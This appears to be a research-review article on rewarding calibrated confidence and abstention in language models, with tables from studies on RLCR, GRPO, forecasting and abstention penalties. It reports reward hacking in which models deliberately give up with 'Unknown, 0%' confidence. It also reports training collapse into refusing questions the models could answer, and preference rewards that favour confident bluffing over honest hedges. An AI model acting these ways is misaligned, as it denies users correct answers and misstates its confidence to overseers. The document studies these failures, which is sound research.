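| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
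| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness minus 0.19 times log loss | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

With the Brier penalty doubled, the model gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones than it did with correctness-only training. We would expect this if the model was giving up on the questions it was least likely to get right. By the end of training, it sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

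For a client, "Unknown, 0%" may be better than a shaky guess, but the model also gives up on questions it could have answered. On DeepMath, a harder maths set, the model trained for correctness got 39% to 53% of questions right, depending on difficulty. With either the doubled Brier penalty or full log loss, accuracy fell to almost zero at every difficulty level.

The incentive doesn't always produce the behaviour, though. On the hard problems in an easier maths set, BigMath, the correctness-only model got 32% right, well below the 50% break-even point. Under the doubled Brier penalty, giving up on these problems should have earned more reward than trying, but accuracy hardly changed. Tan and colleagues leave open when models learn the hack during training. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can detect a missing source before it answers, while a hard maths problem may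 look much like an easy one.

The last row of the table shows that developers can use log loss if they give it a small weight. At any weight, a model still earns slightly more reward by giving up when its chance of being right is close to zero. At a weight of 0.19, this happens only when that chance is below about 1.3%. Tan and colleagues suggest removing even this incentive by clipping, which treats any stated confidence below about 0.5% as 0.5% and any above 99.5% as 99.5%.

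An earlier method, *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), also uses a clipped log reward but scores only the model's confidence in an answer it has already given. If training adjusts only the confidence statement, the model has no incentive to make its answer worse. But Damani and colleagues warn that optimising for calibration alone can still harm accuracy by accident, particularly in larger models, which may learn to give wrong answers with zero confidence.

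### Which way to err

A reward that meets all three conditions is highest for an honest model, but a small model may never become fully honest. The direction of its remaining error then depends partly on which error the reward penalizes less, as Buchweitz and colleagues argued about imperfect forecasters.

The Brier penalty treats overstating and understating confidence equally. Tan and colleagues designed other rewards that meet their conditions but penalize one more than the other. One, the Brier-log hybrid, gives a model with stated confidence c a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, saying "90%" lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and saying "50%" lowers it by only 0.05, so a model that can't state its confidence accurately should err towards caution. Another, Overconfidence-4, penalizes understatement more, with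 "90%" lowering the expected reward by 0.018 and "50%" by 0.024.

Tan and colleagues arranged these rewards on a spectrum. Correctness alone, which does not penalize any level of confidence, is at the overconfident end, followed by the overconfidence rewards, RLCR, a set of underconfidence rewards and the hybrid. Trained models mostly followed this order. On BigMath, training on correctness produced the most overconfident model, while RLCR and the hybrid produced well-calibrated ones. The exception was Qwen 3 on DeepMath, where many replies were in the wrong format.

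The model trained with the hybrid reward also solved only 33%, 23% and 29% of the easy, medium and hard DeepMath problems, compared with 53%, 39% and 42% for the model rewarded for correctness alone. The hybrid reward gives the model no incentive to fail, so the lower accuracy must have some other cause. A reward can meet all three conditions and still be hard to train on.

All these experiments used small models. The three that Tan and colleagues trained had about 2 to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial advisor probably has. A stronger model would probably be better calibrated under a safe reward, but it might also be better at finding the hack under an unsafe one.

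### Confidence in the reasoning, and in other answers

A later paper, *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), tries to reduce RLCR's errors on unfamiliar questions by also asking the model how confident it is in its reasoning. If the answer is right, training penalizes any gap between the model's confidence in its answer and its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is wrong, training penalizes confidence in the reasoning.

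The table gives results for two models trained on maths problems. "Unfamiliar" refers to other reasoning tests and trivia.

| Model and reward | Maths accuracy | Calibration error | Unfamiliar accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, correctness only | 66.6% | 32 | 47.2% | 48 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 16 | 51.0% | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 15 | 51.6% | 17 |
| Llama-8B, correctness only | 59.5% | 35 | 40.5% | 53 |
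| Llama-8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 29 | 42.1% | 28 |
| Llama-8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 25 | 43.3% | 19 |

RLCR lowered the Llama model's maths accuracy by more than 7 points, although in theory it favours the same answers as rewarding correctness alone. The proof shows which reply earns the highest reward, but a model may still be far from giving that reply when training ends.

RL-ARC did better than RLCR in every column, but its extra penalties mean a model no longer maximizes its expected reward by stating its honest confidence. If both penalties had a weight of 1, for example, a model with a 70% chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by stating about 58%. RLCR models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so a general push towards lower confidence may explain part of RL-ARC's advantage on those questions.

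A client who gets one answer with one confidence also doesn't learn what else the answer might be. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR so that a model gives several answers, each with its own confidence. Given a feverish patient who was coughing blood, one model listed tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. Across a set of medical cases, lists of three contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 in three separate replies from an ordinary RLCR model. But the first diagnosis on the list was right less often than the ordinary model's single answer (43% versus 55%). A doctor who can order tests for all three conditions might still prefer the list.

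### Training on real events

When a model forecasts whether an event will happen, it can't switch to an easier answer. It states one probability, and the Brier score alone is enough to reward honesty. But a good forecast often earns a bad reward, because unlikely outcomes sometimes happen. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to produce reasoning that merely rationalises what happened.

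In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. They supplied news headlines from before each forecast date and used the negative Brier score as the reward. The model saw the questions once, in chronological order, since repeating them would have let it memorise the outcomes. For the best version, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts per question. They tested it on 1,265 later questions.

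| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The model before this training | 0.215 | 8.9 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 9.3 |
| The trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 6.2 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 4.3 |

The trained model was more accurate than o1, a much larger model, but less accurate than the market.

More recent systems also learn to search for evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used a Brier reward to train a model that looked up web pages and financial data for more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, and it finished ahead of the four frontier models tested with the same tools. It also learned to make fewer search attempts per forecast, 2.25 instead of 3.8.

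### How a proper reward can still teach exaggeration

Turtel and colleagues first tried a popular training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and got a badly overconfident model. It put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, often at exactly 0% or 100%. It gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press conference. After they removed one step from the algorithm, only 8% of forecasts were in those ranges, though some replies became gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

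The step they removed is a division. For each question, GRPO draws several replies, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a permit has a 70% chance of arriving and the model produces two replies, "60%" and "80%". Under the Brier score:

- If the permit arrives, "80%" scores 0.12 better than "60%".
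- If it doesn't, "80%" scores 0.28 worse.

The two replies tie on average, since 0.7 × 0.12 equals 0.3 × 0.28. But after the division, the better reply gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap between them. Because "80%" is the better reply 70% of the time, it averages +0.4 and "60%" averages −0.4. Training therefore rewards exaggeration even though the underlying score is proper, and pushes the model towards 80% and, by the same logic, on to 100%.

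Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, isolated this effect with a log-loss reward. They began with a minimal model and 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own random chance of "yes". With standard GRPO, the model learned to output 1% for every category with a chance below 50% and 99% for every category above it. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, the calibration error fell from 24 percentage points to 0.2.

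The same pattern appeared when a language model, Qwen3-4B, predicted whether altering a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 29 points with the division and about 4 without it. Models trained with PPO and RLOO, two other algorithms that don't use the division, also had errors of about 4 points. All the versions were on the correct side of 50% in 67% or 68% of their predictions, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

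According to *AlphaBet* (2026), which also leaves out the division, the distortion doesn't always cause overconfidence. When a question has several possible outcomes, the division can make a forecast too extreme or too flat, or shift probability from one outcome to another. The division is harmless only if the rewards within a group vary by the same amount whichever outcome occurs.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

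The best AI forecasters now perform almost as well as the best human ones. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments between teams of bots and professional forecasters on questions about politics, business and science. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is too small to distinguish from luck. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals were still stronger individually, and four of them outscored every bot. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that the bots were slightly behind on yes-or-no questions and slightly ahead on numerical ones, though the samples were small.

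On another test, ForecastBench, several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute's earlier update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected parity in November 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with human forecasts that all date from 2024. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

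Whether AI forecasters' probabilities are too timid or too extreme seems to depend on the system and the questions. Several studies have found them too extreme. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 test on 300 questions from the betting market Kalshi, in which leading models were systematically overconfident and mostly did worse than someone who quoted the base rate. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) likewise describes models' stated probabilities for future events as often overconfident.

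In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), by contrast, four AI agents predicted all 104 matches, and the teams they favoured won more often than the agents' stated probabilities implied. The average calibration error for these picks ranged from 7 percentage points for Gemini to 12 for Claude. But favourites also did better than the bookmaker's odds implied, so even a good forecaster might have looked underconfident in this tournament. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in match forecasts averaged over seven models, although averaging could hide opposite errors in individual models.

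Developers often adjust a model's stated probabilities before reporting them. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, added statistical calibration to counter their models' biases. Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, used Platt scaling in a system that set a record on ForecastBench. Platt scaling fits a formula to past forecasts and outcomes, and the formula then makes new forecasts more or less extreme. If past forecasts were too close to 50%, the formula might square the odds, which turns 70% into 84%. Good calibration in such a system may therefore result as much from the correction as from the reward used to train the model.

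## What does a reward for abstaining teach?

A developer who wants a model to say "I don't know" can reward it for doing so. Binary grading gives no points for abstaining, and RLCR always gives slightly more for an honestly labelled guess than for abstaining. A reward for abstaining sets a threshold, and a model that maximized its expected reward would abstain when its probability of being right was below that threshold and answer when it was above. Real models often learn something cruder, and how much they abstain can depend more on the wording of the prompt or the average difficulty of the training questions than on the size of the reward.

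### The abstention threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns t. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, so the advisor should answer only when p is above t. If the advisor believes the permit has a 70% chance of arriving by March, a flat "yes" earns 0.7 points on average. It should say "yes" if abstaining earns 0.5, and "I don't know" if abstaining earns 0.75.

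A developer can also give nothing for abstaining and subtract L points for an error. An answer then averages p − L(1 − p), which is positive when

p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Kalai and colleagues point out that the two schemes create the same incentives, since subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns the first into the second. They credit the idea of penalizing errors to C. K. Chow, who published it in a 1970 paper on recognition systems that can reject an input instead of guessing what it is.

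The right threshold depends on how much a mistake would harm the listener. Making up the meaning of an acronym, for example, does less harm than making up an elevator's weight limit. On a yes-or-no question, abstaining is never worthwhile if the threshold is below 50%, because one of the two answers is at least 50% likely.

Abstaining hides most of what the advisor believes. Suppose a client asks which city office handles permits for protected buildings, and the threshold is 75%. An advisor who is 74% sure it is the heritage office says "I don't know", and so does one whose best guess has a 5% chance of being right. If the first advisor had named the heritage office, the client could have checked with one phone call. Answers above the threshold also sound the same whether the advisor is 76% or 99% sure.

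### From one threshold to a proper score

A developer can recover the lost detail by scoring the advisor at every threshold at once. Each threshold t is a separate bet on the same answer, and the advisor states a confidence c to accept every bet whose threshold is below c. An accepted bet earns 1 if the answer is right and loses t/(1 − t) if it is wrong, and a declined bet earns nothing. An advisor that overstates its confidence accepts bets that lose on average, and one that understates it declines bets that would gain on average, so the advisor does best by stating its actual confidence.

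Tan and colleagues, whose work on confidence reward hacking appeared earlier, prove that this works for any positive weights w(t) on the bets, provided the total stays finite. The reward for stating confidence c is

- Right answer: ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt
- Wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt

With the weight w(t) = 2(1 − t), the integrals are 2c − c², or 1 − (1 − c)², for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. This is exactly the RLCR reward, which gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty whether the answer is right or wrong. An advisor who says "the heritage office, 70%" gets 0.91 if right and −0.49 if wrong.

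Giving every bet the same weight, w(t) = 1, produces the Brier-log hybrid, which scores a correct answer c and a wrong one c + ln(1 − c). It puts more weight than RLCR on high thresholds, where errors are penalized most, so it punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence.

Tan and colleagues also prove the converse. Any reward that gives a model no reason to misreport its confidence or fail on purpose is a weighted mix of these bets, plus a fixed amount for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones. A reward for abstaining at a single threshold puts all the weight on one bet. The model then gains nothing by distinguishing 5% confidence from 74%, because it declines the bet in both cases.

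### Telling the model the rule

A model can't adjust to a penalty it doesn't know about. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, test questions that state how the grader will score errors and abstentions. They tried this on the same four frontier models and 4,326 SimpleQA questions as before, with and without the safeguard of answering twice and abstaining if the answers disagree. The safeguard had lowered accuracy under ordinary grading, but it raised every score when the prompt stated the rule:

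| Model | No penalty, before and after | Penalty of 1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is not quite comparable to ordinary grading. A model should never abstain when errors carry no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers.

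Stating the scoring rule also helped when no safeguard was used. With a penalty of 1 per error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it had been withholding answers that were often right.

All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that said "I don't know" to everything would have beaten them. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right at a penalty of 3, or fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

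Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real conversations. Their scheme also classifies every reply as right, wrong or an abstention, so it has no category for a hedged guess such as "I'd guess the heritage office".

### Do models follow the threshold or the wording?

A model that abstains more often under a stated rule might not be applying the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, distinguished between abstaining more and applying the rule on 500 trivia questions, using 12 versions of four small open models saved at different stages of training. Some prompts stated the threshold in the wording of Kalai and colleagues. Others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

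| Prompt | No scoring rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should increase abstention.

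Abstention had little room to rise above 93%, but four other models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, had more room and still raised their rates by at most 3.4 points. The models might have given nearly all their answers less than a 50% chance of being right, which would justify abstaining at every threshold. If so, they badly underrated themselves, because by Moon's calibrated estimates they should have answered 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold.

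Without the added line, the models also made choices that no fixed level of confidence in an answer could justify. They declined to answer at one threshold and then answered at a stricter one on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one version.

Moon also tested whether the models could apply a threshold when they didn't have to estimate their chance of being right. The prompt gave a model its own answer, the probability that the answer was right and the scoring rule. The 12 versions still barely responded to the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond, but when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold hardly changed how often they abstained.

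These models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded more to stated penalties. But larger models have also failed to respond to them. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 frontier models with prompts that set the penalty for an error at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong, even when an error lost 100 points and a right answer earned one.

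*I-CALM*, a study of prompts for GPT-5 mini and other models, found that the existence of a reward for abstaining mattered more than its size. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one on 14,267 trivia questions:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold this implies | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 69% |
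| 0.8 | 90% | 65% |

The first 0.2 points of reward for abstaining cut the share of questions answered by 16 percentage points, and the next 0.6 cut it by only 4. With the reward at 0.4, adding five general principles to the prompt, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, cut the share answered from 69% to 56% without changing the payoffs.

Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 should have stopped GPT-5 mini from answering unless it was more than 99% sure, but the share of its answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, the model should never have answered, but it still answered about two-thirds of the questions it could get right.

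The abstentions were still informative. With a reward of 0.4 and the five principles, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and only 19% of those that would have been right. The researchers checked this by asking the model for its best guess after each abstention. But a listener couldn't tell from an "I don't know" which threshold the model had used.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) give a reason why abstentions are informative. They found a pattern of activity in Gemma 3 27B that differed between high- and low-confidence answers. Adding or subtracting this pattern moved the abstention rate between 7% and 66.5%, mostly by shifting the model's confidence between the abstention option and the real answers. The model was therefore using its confidence to decide whether to abstain, whatever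 threshold it applied.

GPT-4o seemed to apply its own confidence threshold when deciding whether to answer. When Kumaran and colleagues let it abstain on 1,000 four-option questions and advised it to play safe, it declined 57% of them, as if it needed to be about 77% sure. They then told it to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained more as this threshold rose, but still declined 47% of questions when it was 10%. It should have answered all of them at that threshold, because even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

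The same instructions had the opposite effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had to try 20 paraphrases to find wording that worked reliably. A developer who tested only one prompt could easily conclude that a model abstains too rarely or too often when a few words in the prompt caused the behavior.

### Training on a penalty

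Training might make a model apply a penalty even if a prompt can't. Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. They train a separate model for each size of penalty.

They first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles in which some people always lie and others always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong. Under these penalties it abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones, so it had evidently learned to tell them apart.

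The effect was weaker on competition maths problems, where they trained Qwen3.5-4B:

| Training penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 point per error removed nearly half the errors, along with about one right answer per hundred problems. A penalty of 10 removed more errors, but also about 26 right answers per hundred problems. Whether the larger penalty is worthwhile depends on how much an error harms the client. If an error loses 10 points, the model trained with the penalty of 10 averages 0.35 points per problem, while the model trained without a penalty averages −0.25. If an error loses only 1 point, the model trained with the penalty of 10 averages 0.60, well below the 0.81 of the model trained with a penalty of 1.

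A developer can also combine these models. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each problem to the most cautious model first and moved to the next whenever a model abstained. On the maths problems, the chain got 90% right with an average of 1.6 queries, compared with 91% for a majority vote among 16 answers from the model trained without a penalty. Knowing which model answered also gives the client some indication of how reliable the answer is, since answers from the most cautious model are the most likely to be right. This restores some of the detail that a single abstention hides, as averaging over thresholds does.

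### How training can silence a model

When Mohamadi and colleagues raised the penalty on the logic puzzles to 20, the model learned to abstain on everything and earned 0 points. A model of the same size trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 points when they scored it with a penalty of 20, so training at 20 had failed to find a better policy that a model of this size could learn.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. Suppose half the questions are hard, and a model has a 90% chance of getting each easy question right and a 20% chance for each hard one. With a penalty of 4.5 points for a wrong answer, the threshold for answering is about an 82% chance of being right. The model should answer the easy questions, which earn an average of 0.45 points each, and decline the hard ones, which would lose an average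 of 3.4.

But a model that starts by answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question. The same weights affect whether it answers easy questions and hard ones, so training can quickly reduce this loss by making the model less likely to answer anything. The model then stops answering easy questions along with the hard ones.

Once the model has almost stopped answering, it can hardly learn to start again, because it is no longer rewarded for answering the easy questions. If a is the probability of answering, the push from the reward is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but 0.008 when it answers 0.8% of the time. Developers usually add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that the same factor weakens that pull.

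The researchers reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions. On 500 questions the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it still got 94–97% right, so it was abstaining on questions it could still answer correctly. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

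A developer watching the average reward could miss the failure, because the reward rises towards zero as the model stops losing points. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the collapse lasted about 6,000 steps before the model started answering again. Mohamadi and colleagues saw something similar with a penalty of 10. Their model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles at step 80 but on only 10% by step 300.

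In the analysis, collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average, and Che and colleagues built their training mix to meet that condition. They note that two other methods with a penalty of 1 reduced false answers without runaway refusal. A developer who wants a high penalty could probably lower the risk of collapse by starting training with questions the model mostly gets right.

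### One model for every threshold

Training a separate model for every penalty is impractical for an advisor with many kinds of client. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on maths problems with the penalty stated in each prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a clearer failure, in which the model's refusals didn't depend on the stated threshold and were too frequent even when the threshold was zero.

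*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces that failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the same step that taught forecasting models to exaggerate. Suppose a group has six "I don't know" replies and two wrong answers. Each wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. After the division, each wrong answer counts as −1.73 and each abstention as +0.58 at both thresholds, so the model can't learn from this group that an error is worse at 90%. Only groups that also contain a right answer preserve any of the difference, and these were rare.

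Che and colleagues found a related distortion. When at most one reply in a group is an answer, the division makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1, which moves the threshold to 50%. If the intended threshold is 82%, training then encourages answers with a 50–82% chance of being right, which it should discourage.

He and colleagues removed the division, which exposed another problem. The penalty for a wrong answer is 9 at a threshold of 90% but would be 99 at 99%, and a few such errors can dominate training. They therefore multiplied all rewards by 1 − t, where t is the threshold, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − t on average, so the change does not alter the threshold. They phased it in gradually because the model learned less about when to abstain with the smaller rewards.

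The resulting 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the threshold in its prompt. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it abstained on rose from 19% to 49%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 68% to 81%, averaged over eight tests. The earlier failures therefore don't show that one model can't learn many thresholds. But a client still can't take the threshold literally, because only 81% of the model's answers were right when it was asked for answers at least 90% likely to be right.

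Moon tried a simpler method, training a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate correct decisions about whether to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it hadn't seen in training and where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer more questions at lower thresholds. Both versions were fragile, however. At a threshold of 75%, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions the first version answered from 1% to more than 90%.

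### A threshold outside the model

A developer can avoid these problems by having the model answer every question and state its confidence, then using ordinary software to show only the answers above a confidence threshold. Che and colleagues recommend this approach. They trained the same models with a Brier-style reward for confidence plus a larger reward for correctness, and applied the threshold only afterwards. The 7-billion-parameter model, which had stopped answering under the penalty, answered 98% of questions and got 94% right. However, the researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so they haven't shown that the method works when the model states its confidence in words.

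An external threshold also preserves the advisor's stated confidence. Software can show the answer "heritage office, 74%" to a client who needs 60% confidence and hide it from one who needs 90%, without retraining the advisor.

Moon compared such a threshold with the "I abstain" line. After each answer, Moon asked the model in a new chat whether the answer was correct, then converted the response into a probability using a formula fitted to graded examples. With this method, a stricter threshold can never lead to more answers. The score in the table is the average number of points above what a model would earn by always abstaining.

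| Threshold | Answered, line and external | Right when answered, line and external | Score, line and external |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7%, 46% | 82%, 71% | 0.025, 0.092 |
| 75% | 9%, 17% | 84%, 82% | 0.008, 0.012 |
| 90% | 8%, 4% | 81%, 89% | −0.005, 0.001 |

The external threshold was clearly better at 50%, mainly because it let the models answer far more questions. At 75%, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and at 90% neither method did much better than always abstaining.

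Other comparisons are mixed. Zong and colleagues ranked each model's answers by stated confidence and kept the same number of top answers as the model had chosen to give under their full prompt. This selection had a slightly lower error rate than the model's own choices for GPT-5 mini (32% against 36%), but a higher one for Llama-3-8B (57% against 52%). Mohamadi and colleagues found that models trained for a single error penalty outscored an RLCR-style model with a threshold on its stated confidence whenever errors were penalized, especially when the penalty was large.

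The external threshold also depends on graded examples that resemble the questions clients will ask. With only 100 examples, one of Moon's models scored worse at the 75% threshold than it would have by always abstaining, though 200 were enough for it to score slightly better. Moon also fitted the formula to one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. The software showed 29% of the answers at the 75% threshold, but so many were wrong that the models would again have scored better by always abstaining.

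## Do preference-based rewards teach a model to sound certain or to be vague?

Preference-based rewards can teach a model both to sound certain and to be vague. The rewards are based on which of two replies a rater prefers, and raters usually choose before anyone knows whether the advice was right. Reward models tend to penalize expressions of doubt such as "I'm not sure", so an advisor can get a higher reward by sounding certain. Some reward models also score vague answers highly, and these are hard to prove wrong.

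### How choices become a reward

The reward model gives every reply a number, its reward, so that the numbers predict which of two replies a rater will choose. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, apply it to language models in this way, where r is the reward:

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

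If two replies have the same reward, the rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. If one reply's reward is 1 point higher, its chance of being chosen is 73%, and if it is 3 points higher, 95%. These chances depend only on the gap between the rewards, so adding 10 points to every reply's reward would not change them.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives log loss on the rater's choice as the usual penalty for training the reward model. If raters choose "yes" over "probably yes" 60% of the time, the penalty is lowest when the reward for "yes" is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

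Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest preference into a strong habit. "Yes" gets a higher reward than "probably yes" on every question of this kind, so an advisor trained only to maximize reward would end up always saying "yes", although 40% of raters preferred the hedge. Developers usually limit this effect by subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Suppose the original model gives each reply half the time, and the penalty is 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. The best policy then has odds of e^(0.405/0.1) in favour of "yes", which is the raters' odds of 1.5 raised to the tenth power. That is about 58 to 1, so the advisor still says "yes" 98% of the time.

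Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the advisor directly on the choices and gives it the same incentive.

### How many errors a rater has to catch

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows when hedging would earn more. Suppose a flat claim earns 1 point unless the rater notices that it is wrong, in which case it earns nothing. Let p be the chance that the claim is right, and d the chance that the rater catches an error when there is one. A flat claim then earns 1 − d(1 − p) on average. A hedge earns h whatever the truth is, because it contains no firm claim for the rater to catch. Committing pays when

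1 − d(1 − p) > h

Take the permit, with p at 0.7, and suppose raters like a hedge somewhat less than an unchallenged flat claim, so that h is 0.8. Hedging pays only if d is above 0.2/0.3. The rater has to catch more than two errors in three. For an advisor that is less sure, less checking is enough:

| Chance that the claim is right | Errors the rater must catch before hedging pays |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22% |
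| 30% | 29% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 90% | Hedging never pays |

If raters caught every error, the condition would become p > h, the same as the abstention threshold when h is the reward for abstaining. If they catch fewer than one error in five, a flat claim gets a higher reward than the hedge even when the advisor is sure the claim is false.

Raters judge advice about the permit long before March, so d is close to zero. The model then gets more reward for committing if raters even slightly prefer flat claims to hedges. Human experts who want to seem competent have much the same reason to bluff when nobody checks their predictions.

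### Do people mark down uncertain advice?

The best-known experiments suggest that people dislike unsure advisors more than they dislike uncertain advice. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisors. They judged confident advisors more favourably than advisors who said they were "not sure". But they did not judge advisors less favourably for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one event was "more likely" than another.

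According to Chicago Booth's research summary, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, most participants who had to choose directly between advisors picked the one who included uncertainty. The exception was the word "probably", which participants disliked when a confident-seeming advisor added it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later put confidence intervals around an advisor's numerical estimates. In all but one of the studies that tested this, participants were at least somewhat more likely to choose the advisor's forecast over their own when it included an interval.

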